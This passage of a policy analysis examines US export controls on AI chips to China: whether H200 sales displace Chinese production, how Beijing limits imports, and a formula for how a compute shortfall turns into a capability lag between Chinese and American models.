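net gain to the rival = compute sold − displacement

McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s, or 3 million H100-equivalents, in 2026.

| Displacement | Domestic compute never built | Net gain | Possible within 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 million | Yes |
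| Half | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | No |
| Full | 3 million | 0 | No |

The last two rows are impossible within a year because all Chinese chipmakers together are likely to produce only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Even if the sale stopped all Chinese AI chip production, China would still gain 1.9 million. McGuire's own assumptions about Huawei's output give a similar limit of roughly 650,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

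McGuire estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make on its own in a year until 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would give each company 750,000, nearly three times the roughly 275,000 H200-equivalents in xAI's Colossus, the largest data centre at the time. IFP calculated that unlimited H200 sales could shrink the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times.

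Three million is a high figure. CNAS (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule would permit sales equivalent to nearly 900,000 H200s, or 2.3 million if the administration approved every type of chip that the rule newly allows. At 900,000, China produces enough chips that imports could displace an equal amount of domestic production. But Chinese chipmakers would then lose four-fifths of their output, which is hard to imagine while customers are waiting for their chips.

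The formula leaves out two effects, which work in opposite directions. Some buyers of legal H200s would otherwise have bought smuggled chips, so China's total would rise by less than the number sold, without Huawei losing those sales. But Nvidia's chips do more work than Huawei's at the same rated speed. Suppose H200s run at 40% utilisation in training and Ascends at 15%, the upper estimate for Meituan's large run. Even if every H200 displaced Ascends of equal rated speed, the H200s would give China more than twice the training capacity of the chips they replaced.

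### The same sale five years on

Displacement can be much larger over several years, because a delay in building factories reduces output in every later year. Its size depends on how fast Chinese production would have grown without the sale. The table starts from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and applies three assumed growth rates. For each rate, it shows how long the sale would have to delay the whole expansion, from 2027 on, to displace 1.5 million or 3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030.

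| Yearly growth | Chinese output, 2027–2030 | Delay for half displacement | Delay for full displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.9 million | 11 months | 26 months |
| 50% | 13.4 million | 3.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 100% | 33 million | Under 1 month | Under 2 months |

The top growth rate leads to 17.6 million H100-equivalents in 2030, near the top of the range in Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei. On that path, a two-month delay would be enough to offset the entire sale. People who expect China's chip industry to grow quickly should therefore take the backfire argument more seriously than people who think it is stuck. McGuire, who expects Huawei to fall further behind, can reasonably ignore long-run displacement, but Huang has good reason to worry about it, since he says China is "right behind us".

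But the table gives an H100-equivalent in 2030 the same weight as one in 2026, although it will be worth less. Three million H100-equivalents are about 13% of Nvidia's likely output in 2026 but only about 3% in 2028. If the aim is to keep the United States ahead, early compute counts for several times as much as late compute, so the delay would have to be correspondingly longer.

A single year's sales probably wouldn't discourage investment for long either. Chinese chipmakers would cut back mainly if they expected Nvidia to keep selling, but continued sales would also add to China's compute. In McGuire's case, another 4.5 million H200s go to China in 2027. Cancelling both years' sales would then require displacing 7.5 million H100-equivalents, which is nearly all of the output in the table's slowest case.

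It is also unclear how the sale would cause even a two-month delay. SMIC's and CXMT's growth depends mostly on machines, yields and government money. Sales of American chips affect the first two only indirectly, so the backfire argument holds only if Beijing or Chinese investors lose interest in domestic chips when foreign ones become available.

### How Beijing limits purchases

In 2025, Chinese regulators blocked imports of the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D. McGuire thought at the time that refusing the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the much faster H200, but by mid-May 2026 Chinese companies still hadn't bought any. Trump said, as quoted by Brookings, that "they chose not to" and wanted to develop their own. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwells, but a government that only wanted more compute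 would probably have taken the H200s in the meantime.

Brookings compares the policy to China's treatment of payment cards. In the early 2000s, Chinese authorities refused to license Visa and Mastercard for domestic payments, although both had better networks than the local company, UnionPay. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction in China only in 2024, when UnionPay was already a full competitor. American export controls did not cause that policy. Chinese officials accepted worse service for about two decades to build a domestic industry, and they may well have wanted to do the same with AI chips.

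The controls gave China a further reason to build its own stack. Brookings argues that Washington's reversals on the H20 convinced Chinese officials that they could never rely on American supply. Selling chips now won't easily undo that distrust, since a new administration or Congress could stop the sales again. The strategy of keeping China "hooked" on American chips works only if buyers trust the seller, and years of changing rules have made that trust unlikely.

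In July 2026 Beijing partly relented and offered to let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that applicants had to state how many they needed and why. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) puts the total under discussion at less than half of what they had requested. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

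Beijing's limits on imports keep foreign chips from displacing many domestic ones. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so Beijing lets in a limited number of foreign chips for that purpose and reserves inference, where Chinese chips do better, for domestic suppliers. Even the reported ceiling of 200,000 H200s would equal less than a fifth of China's own 2026 production.

However, every large training run that moves to H200s deprives Huawei of a chance to find and fix software faults, even if Huawei sells just as many chips. This effect would be hard to measure, but it is the most plausible way for a small number of H200s to slow the domestic stack.

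Beijing evidently believes that foreign chips can hold back its own industry. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by Brookings, writes that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and leave Chinese companies with less incentive to improve their software for local hardware. The backfire argument includes the same prediction. But Beijing responds by buying fewer chips, so Washington can't slow the domestic stack very much by offering more.

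The RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies reportedly ordered could be a better test, because inference cards compete with Ascends more directly than H200s do. If Beijing lets in most of the cards ordered, it presumably expects domestic supply to fall well short of demand for some time.

### Orders, prices and investment

Chinese buyers were already turning to local suppliers before the July decision. *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) describes how this shift in spending was changing China's AI data centre construction. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it couldn't meet demand, which is the best evidence that Nvidia's sales displace almost no domestic sales for now. If a customer buys from Nvidia because Huawei can't fill its order, China gains a chip it wouldn't otherwise have.

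Foreign competition could still reduce Huawei's income by forcing it to lower prices. If Huawei sells 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, every $1,000 off the average price costs it $1.5 billion. Stan reports that Huawei spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development, so even a cut of several thousand dollars per chip would leave it with a large budget. Lower prices would hurt smaller chip designers more, because they have no phone or network business to support them.

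Government money is less sensitive to prices, and China was spending heavily on chips well before the controls of October 2022. ITIF gives the size of three national funds:

| Year | National chip fund (billion yuan) | Increase over the previous fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | |
| 2019 | 204 | 47% |
| 2024 | 344 | 69% |

China's first chip fund came eight years before the AI chip controls. ITIF cites the historian Chris Miller's estimate that China has probably invested the equivalent of the American CHIPS Act almost every year since 2014. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes the $47.5 billion fund of 2024 as the third round in a decade.

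If the third fund had grown by 47%, like the second, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. The remaining 45 billion, roughly $6 billion, is a crude guess at how much the 2022 controls added, and it could be far too high or too low. The 2019 fund may have been a reaction to American pressure on Huawei, and the funds are only part of China's support for chipmaking. ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* relays a Reuters report, published soon after the October 2022 controls, that Beijing was preparing more than 1 trillion yuan of support.

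Much of any increase in investment is also a response to the controls on chipmaking machines rather than chips. China's imports of these machines fell by 32.5% after October 2022, according to *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a study by the South Korean research institute KIEP. Beijing would have had to pay for domestic replacements even if Nvidia had been free to sell China every chip it made. Washington therefore can't undo that investment by allowing H200 sales while it still withholds the machines.

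### What happened to other companies under export controls

Economists have measured how Chinese companies responded to earlier controls, and their results seem to conflict. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses. BIS had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

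The first group's imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and its imports from all countries by 55.4%. These companies raised research spending by 49.1% and filed 41.3% more patents. Their Chinese suppliers responded even more strongly, filing more than four times as many patents related to the restricted products.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for companies on the Entity List, Washington's list of restricted foreign parties. Their patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. A third study, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), estimates that listing reduced companies' revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, with no significant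 effect on their solvency. It also cites several studies in which listed companies innovated more, so the evidence on patents leans somewhat towards the backfire argument.

Considering suppliers separately resolves part of the conflict. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, which fits the much larger increase among suppliers after the 2007 rule. Huawei is like those suppliers when Alibaba can't buy from Nvidia. But Huawei is also on the Entity List, and its own suppliers can't buy the best machines, so it also resembles the companies that shrank.

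None of the three studies measures how much the domestic industry produced, which matters most for displacement. Patents and research spending show effort, but a company that spends 49% more to replace an import may still end up with a worse product at a higher price. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) makes a similar leap when it argues that controls on Huawei failed because the company is more innovative than before. Huawei may well be more innovative, but it still makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia.

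### The Sunway TaihuLight

Opponents of the controls often cite the 2015 restrictions on Chinese supercomputing. In February of that year the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, and Intel could no longer supply processors for a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 and ran on 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 processors.

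The denial can't have started that project, though it may have brought it more money or prestige. Only 16 months separated the two events, too short a time to design a processor, make 41,000 of them and assemble the machine. An earlier processor in the same family had already powered a supercomputer in Jinan in 2011. The new machine also came from a different group from the one denied chips. Cao and colleagues record that the United States listed the Wuxi centre that houses it and a Shanghai processor-design centre only in 2021, so neither was among the customers that Washington cut off in 2015.

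Tianhe-2 itself is better evidence of what the denial did. Its operators replaced the Intel chips they were denied with a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and completed the upgrade around the end of 2017, roughly two years late. They had presented the accelerator in July 2015, only months after the denial, so work on it had probably begun before the denial. The denial delayed one machine, but it also lost the United States a customer and brought into use a Chinese chip that might otherwise have stayed in the laboratory.

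Neither machine needed nearly as many chips as AI does. A government can pay for 41,000 processors for a prestigious supercomputer even if most of the dies on each wafer fail. Huawei has to make 1.5 million AI chips in a year, about half of them with high-bandwidth memory, which China has only begun to produce.

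## From less compute to slower AI progress

A developer with less compute than its rival can usually build the same model later, once it has better methods and more chips. The length of the delay depends on how much less compute it has and how fast the field is advancing.

### A rule for the lag

Better software can make up for having fewer chips. Epoch AI describes progress in AI software as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. If a new method halves the operations needed, algorithmic efficiency doubles, and everyone who adopts the method can do twice as much with the same chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

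Suppose the leader's effective compute starts at 1 and grows g-fold a year. The follower uses the same algorithms on one r-th of the hardware. After t years the leader has g^t and the follower has g^t / r, so the follower reaches the leader's starting level when g^t = r. Taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

L = ln r / ln g

In 2026 Nvidia is making about 25 times as much AI compute as Huawei, so r = 25 is a natural starting point. If only hardware improves, by a factor of 4.2 a year, the lag is ln 25 / ln 4.2, or about 2.2 years. If algorithmic efficiency also rises sixfold a year, the combined growth factor g is about 25 and the lag is about one year.

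More recent figures change this only slightly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Together these rates make g about 20 and the lag 13 months.

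Efficiency is much harder to measure than hardware. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public data sets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, that is about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. But the test left out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A good deal of recent progress has come from that stage.

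Other evidence suggests that progress sped up in 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports another METR finding, that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago. If two years of algorithmic gains now fit into one, efficiency rises 36-fold a year and g is about 120.

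The right value of r is also debatable. Counting only Huawei's output leaves out China's foreign chips. With those included, mainland China had 8–9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Compute is unevenly spread among developers. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites the Center for Technology & Statecraft's estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300s by the end of 2026. That is five times as much as ByteDance's Seed team and at least 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

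| Comparison | r | Lag if g = 4.2 | Lag if g = 20 | Lag if g = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic to ByteDance Seed | 5 | 13 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Rest of the world to mainland China | 11 | 20 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Nvidia's output to Huawei's | 25 | 27 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| OpenAI or Anthropic to DeepSeek | 36 | 30 months | 14 months | 9 months |

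Because the lag depends on the logarithm of r, large changes in hardware affect it only modestly. At g = 20, doubling a follower's compute shortens its lag by less than three months, whether the extra chips come from Huawei, Nvidia or smuggling.

Faster progress also shortens the lag without making the follower stronger relative to the leader. With r = 25, the leader has 25 times as much effective compute at every moment, whatever the value of g. Eight months of very fast progress can create as large a gap between two models as two years of slow progress did, so a shrinking lag in months does not always mean that China is catching up.

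### Why a follower can do better than the rule

A country with few chips can devote a larger share of them to one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, while Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max and the Beijing startup Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking. The GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max figures are speculative, but by these estimates GPT-5's training run was only about 4 times as large as Alibaba's and 16 times as large as Moonshot's. American developers don't put all their compute into frontier training. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

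Followers can also learn from the leader which directions work. OpenAI released o1-mini, one of its first models to use long step-by-step reasoning, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and it scores slightly higher than o1-mini on Epoch AI's capability index.

Published methods and open-weight models spread quickly among Chinese developers. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied code repositories for language models to modify them. Around major American policy events, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per repository for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted their attention towards compression, more efficient inference and other ways to save compute.

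The timing can't prove that the controls caused this shift, since Chinese companies had other reasons to want cheaper models. But the finding is plausible, so a shortage of chips may lead the follower to develop more efficient algorithms and make up some of the lost time.

Some published methods are less useful than others to a developer with few chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. It concludes that hardware controls are unlikely to stop the compute-independent advances but may substantially affect the compute-dependent ones, which often bring the largest improvements. Two developers with different amounts of compute can therefore gain different amounts from the same paper, which the simple rule doesn't account for.

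A further shortcut is distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger model's outputs. In the original technique, the weaker model learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each possible next word fragment, which requires direct access to the stronger model. A developer with only a customer account can still train the weaker model on the stronger model's answers, or use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers. The stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error that made those answers good.

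Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese developers. The analyst also found that Chinese scores on one popular index began to rise faster than American scores between August and October 2025. This is weak evidence of distillation, as the analyst acknowledges, because developers can also train directly for a well-known index.

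Distillation fits into the rule as a factor c, the amount by which borrowed outputs raise the follower's efficiency above the leader's:

L = ln (r / c) / ln g

With r = 25, g = 20 and c = 5, the lag falls from 13 months to about 6. The follower loses this advantage as it catches up, because there is then no stronger model to copy. The advantage also depends on what American companies release. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's best internal model in November was well ahead of its best public one, Claude Fable 5.2. 虎嗅网 adds that American developers are making their models' outputs harder to use for training.

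### Experiments, users and agents

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, makes the strongest recent case for the importance of algorithms. According to 机器之心's summary of the post, algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single run.

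Reinforcement learning is part of the reason. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, repeats Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models with almost identical pretraining loss. On Anthropic's capability index, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

A run of 10²⁶ operations is within China's reach. At the 15% utilisation estimated earlier for Meituan's large run, it would take three months on about 114,000 Ascend 910Cs, roughly twice as many chips as Meituan reportedly used. The controls can make such a run slower and more expensive, but they probably can't prevent it.

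Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, generating artificial training data, reinforcement learning and the final training run. At the B200's speed and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.3 million chip-days. That would take 26 days on DeepSeek's estimated share of at most about 50,000 chips, compared with 17 hours on Anthropic's estimated 1.8 million.

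Anthropic would never use its whole fleet in this way, since most of the chips are needed for other work. But a developer that can run dozens of large experiments can discard the bad ideas and put the good ones into its next model. DeepSeek has to choose its experiments much more carefully. Many of the algorithmic gains that Kaplan describes probably came from experiments whose compute isn't counted in the total for the final training run.

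Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures, because its disclosure supports its case that American regulators should lower the training threshold for safety obligations from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. Still, Kaplan's two claims are consistent with each other, and both count against any policy that aims to stop one particular model. A policy that aims to slow the rival's rate of discovery has a better chance of working.

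AI agents are making research depend even more directly on compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research is done by AI. 虎嗅网 reports that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of that research in February 2026 and 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI agents did the equivalent of half a working day per researcher per day in May and 5.7 working days in October. OpenAI was also running 68% more experiments per experimenter than in 2025.

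A developer with few chips can't run as many agents, so its own algorithms may improve more slowly, which would widen its lag behind the leader. If the leader's effective compute grew 20-fold a year and the follower's 15-fold, the follower would fall a further 1.3 months behind each year. Published methods and distillation would offset some of this, but a leader can refuse to publish what its agents find.

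Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for generated text was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply it. A company that is short of chips has to ration its service, raise prices or take capacity away from research, and with each choice it loses revenue, users or progress.

Prices are mixed evidence of how much limited compute is hurting Chinese companies. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. 虎嗅网 reports that by early December, the Chinese developer Zhipu's new GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on a standard set of tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored much higher. A model that writes long answers is expensive on any chip, so scarce hardware is only one possible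 reason for GLM's price.

Chinese developers say openly that they are short of compute. Yan Junjie of MiniMax named it as the biggest constraint on building M4, the highest-ranked Chinese model at the time. Companies' large requests for H200s and the high prices they pay for servers also suggest a shortage. This supporting evidence matters because a founder whose model is behind has some reason to blame his equipment.

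### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts measure the capability lag as the time since American models first reached the level of the best current Chinese model. How long Chinese developers will need to match the best current American model is closer to what policymakers want to know, but any estimate of that is partly a forecast.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, so solving hard problems counts for more than solving easy ones. Epoch AI found that the frontier model by this measure was American at every point from 2023 to 2025, and that Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

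CAISI used a similar method for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were more than 12 times as high. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5.

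In DeepSeek's own report, the same model looks only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers couldn't have trained on. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap was much smaller on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but its method is public and its result is close to Epoch AI's average.

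Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, seemed to narrow the gap in July 2026. scaling01 estimated its lag with two indexes and got very different answers.

| Source | Chinese model or period | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's own tests | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 months |
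| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |

Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index's weight at the time, and the index didn't adjust for difficulty. scaling01 therefore prefers the Epoch index, although Epoch's score for Kimi K3 was preliminary. The analyst expected Moonshot or Zhipu to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 8.6 to 8.8 months after its April release, around the end of December 2026, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months.

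Open-weight models provide another check, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI found that the best open models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. It also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months. The frontier has probably been rising faster in 2026, which makes the lag look shorter in months than in points.

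Some widely quoted figures give the US-China AI gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October.

Such percentages are a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time, because scores bunch together when a test becomes easy. On one set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 got 90% right and GPT-5.5 got 96%. DeepSeek V4 scored only six points lower but made two and a half times as many mistakes.

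The gap seems to have widened in the autumn. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index that gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks. 虎嗅网 reports that by early December the best American score on this version had risen from 58 to 65 and the best Chinese score from 46 to 47, which increased the gap from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month. These gaps aren't comparable with January's gap of 4, because the tests changed.

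Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months and blamed both export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A few weeks of American releases could also explain much of the change. Chinese developers may respond with stronger models in early 2027, and it won't be clear until then whether the trend has turned.

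For now, the evidence seems to best support a lag of roughly five to nine months, shorter than the 13 months that the simple rule gives for r = 25 and g = 20. A seven-month lag corresponds to r of about 6, so devoting a larger share of compute to training, borrowing methods and distillation would together have to offset a factor of about 4. If progress is closer to 120-fold a year, the rule gives eight months without any of these.

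### What a small lag says about the controls

Nobody can observe the lag that China would have had without the controls, but the rule gives a way to estimate how much they add. Suppose they reduce China's compute by a factor of k. Subtracting the lag without controls from the lag with them gives

ln (r / c) / ln g − ln (r / kc) / ln g = ln k / ln g

The size of the original gap and the benefit of distillation both cancel out. At g = 20, the controls add 2.8 months to the lag if they halve China's compute and 6.4 months if they cut it to a fifth. A measured lag of seven months is compatible with either reduction, but with the larger one, Chinese developers would be less than a month behind without the controls.

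The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would have used the extra chips as productively as the ones they have. It also doesn't hold if they would have reached the frontier without the controls, because there would be nothing left to copy. But it shows that distillation can keep the lag small even if the controls have set Chinese developers back many months, so Kimi K3 isn't proof that the controls failed.

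It may also be too early to see the full effect of the controls. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that AI progress slows perhaps two to three years after growth in compute does. Chinese developers still have the H800s they bought before October 2023, and Huawei was still using up stockpiled foreign memory in 2026, so models released this year partly reflect the looser rules of earlier years. If that guess is right, the full effect of the tighter memory and foundry rules won't be visible before 2027 or 2028.

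A long lag wouldn't prove that the export controls worked either, because developers differ in more than compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, over seven times its estimate for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower. scaling01 found that Google, despite having plenty of chips, was behind the leading Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index in July. Chinese companies might trail OpenAI and Anthropic by several months even if they had all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

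### Military uses

The controls have hardly any effect on many military applications of AI, because these need little compute. A drone that recognises vehicles runs a small model on a small onboard chip, far below the thresholds in the rules. If training such a model takes 10²⁰ operations, a single H100 could do it in three days, and so could a handful of chips that the controls never covered. Guidance, sensor processing and satellite image analysis also need little compute, although an army that wants to process every image from a large satellite network needs more hardware.

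Weapons simulation needs a supercomputer, but one machine can serve a whole programme, and China has already built such machines with its own processors. Denying chips to one laboratory may delay a project, as it did with Tianhe-2, but China's total supply of AI chips has little effect on weapons simulation.

Large amounts of compute matter for military power through frontier models, and cyberattack is the best-measured example. The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One benchmark measured whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. CAISI had earlier found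 a similar gap on hacking problems, where DeepSeek V4 scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

These gaps are wider than the general lag would lead one to expect, and Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 included no cyber tests. Chinese developers may have put less effort into their models' hacking ability than into the coding and agent tasks that customers notice. If so, a state programme could narrow the gap by training an existing Chinese model further, which takes much less compute than building a new one.

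Running a model for military purposes also takes fewer chips than serving the public. At the speed Huawei measured for DeepSeek-R1, one Ascend 910C could serve up to 97 users or agents at once, and 10,000 chips could serve nearly a million. Newer models and agents that read long documents would reduce these numbers a lot. Even so, 10,000 chips are less than 1% of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026, and Beijing can supply its armed forces first.

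China's military is therefore unlikely to run out of chips for the models it already has. The controls affect it mainly by delaying better models. A delay of several months could matter a lot in cyber operations, where attackers and defenders both depend on having the strongest model, but it would matter much less for a missile or drone that stays in service for 20 years.

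## When the controls stop slowing the rival

The controls slow China only while foreign chips, machines or parts would give it something its own industry can't. They would stop slowing it if Chinese factories made enough AI chips at a competitive cost, developers were content with the software for those chips, and no step of production depended on a supplier that Washington or its allies could cut off. China may meet these conditions years apart, so some controls could lose their effect long before others.

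### Four conditions

| Condition | Measure | Threshold | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made chips cover domestic demand | Price of Nvidia servers in mainland China compared with the price abroad | At most 20% higher | Mainland price of an H200 server has tripled in a year |
| Their cost nears that of foreign chips | Cost per useful operation compared with Nvidia's best chip | At most 1.5 times | 3.4 to 9 times for arithmetic |
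| Software no longer deters developers | Utilisation in large training runs compared with Nvidia chips | At least 80% | Roughly 20–40%, judging by Meituan's run |
| Production needs no controlled machine or part | Output after all foreign machines, parts and servicing stop | No fall for two years | SMIC still depends on ASML's scanners |

The thresholds are judgement calls, but China misses them by so much that the exact numbers hardly matter yet.

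Market share is a poor measure of whether supply covers demand. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports TrendForce's forecast that Chinese chipmakers will soon dominate the domestic market. It also cites the investment firm Bernstein's estimate that Nvidia's share will fall from 66% in 2024 to 8% in 2026. Jensen Huang said in May that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to Forkast. Yet TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes a widening gap between China's demand for compute and the available supply.

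Prices are a better guide. If Ascends were plentiful and good enough, few companies would pay $900,000 for a server with eight H200s.

The cost condition combines a chip's price with the work it does:

cost per useful operation = price / (rated speed × utilisation × working life)

Blablová and Rahman estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910B and Nvidia's H100 offered the same 16-bit speed per dollar in 2022, and that Nvidia's B200 offered 2.2 times as much as the Ascend 910C in 2024. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much as the Ascend 950DT. If the B300 runs at 40% utilisation and the Ascend at 15%, the ratio rises to about 9. These comparisons use different number formats and many estimated prices, but they suggest that Huawei is moving away from the threshold. The exception is memory bandwidth, which costs about the same from either company, so Huawei may already meet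 the condition for some inference.

Nvidia's price outside China is the right one to compare, because Chinese companies would pay close to that without the controls. Ascends look much more competitive at today's mainland prices, largely because of the controls.

Huawei wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). But in July, Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) found that Nvidia still dominated frontier training in China. The clearest sign of mature software would be a leading Chinese developer choosing Ascends for pre-training even though it could freely buy Nvidia chips.

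A large order placed during a shortage is weaker evidence. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek must have some confidence in them, but it has few alternatives.

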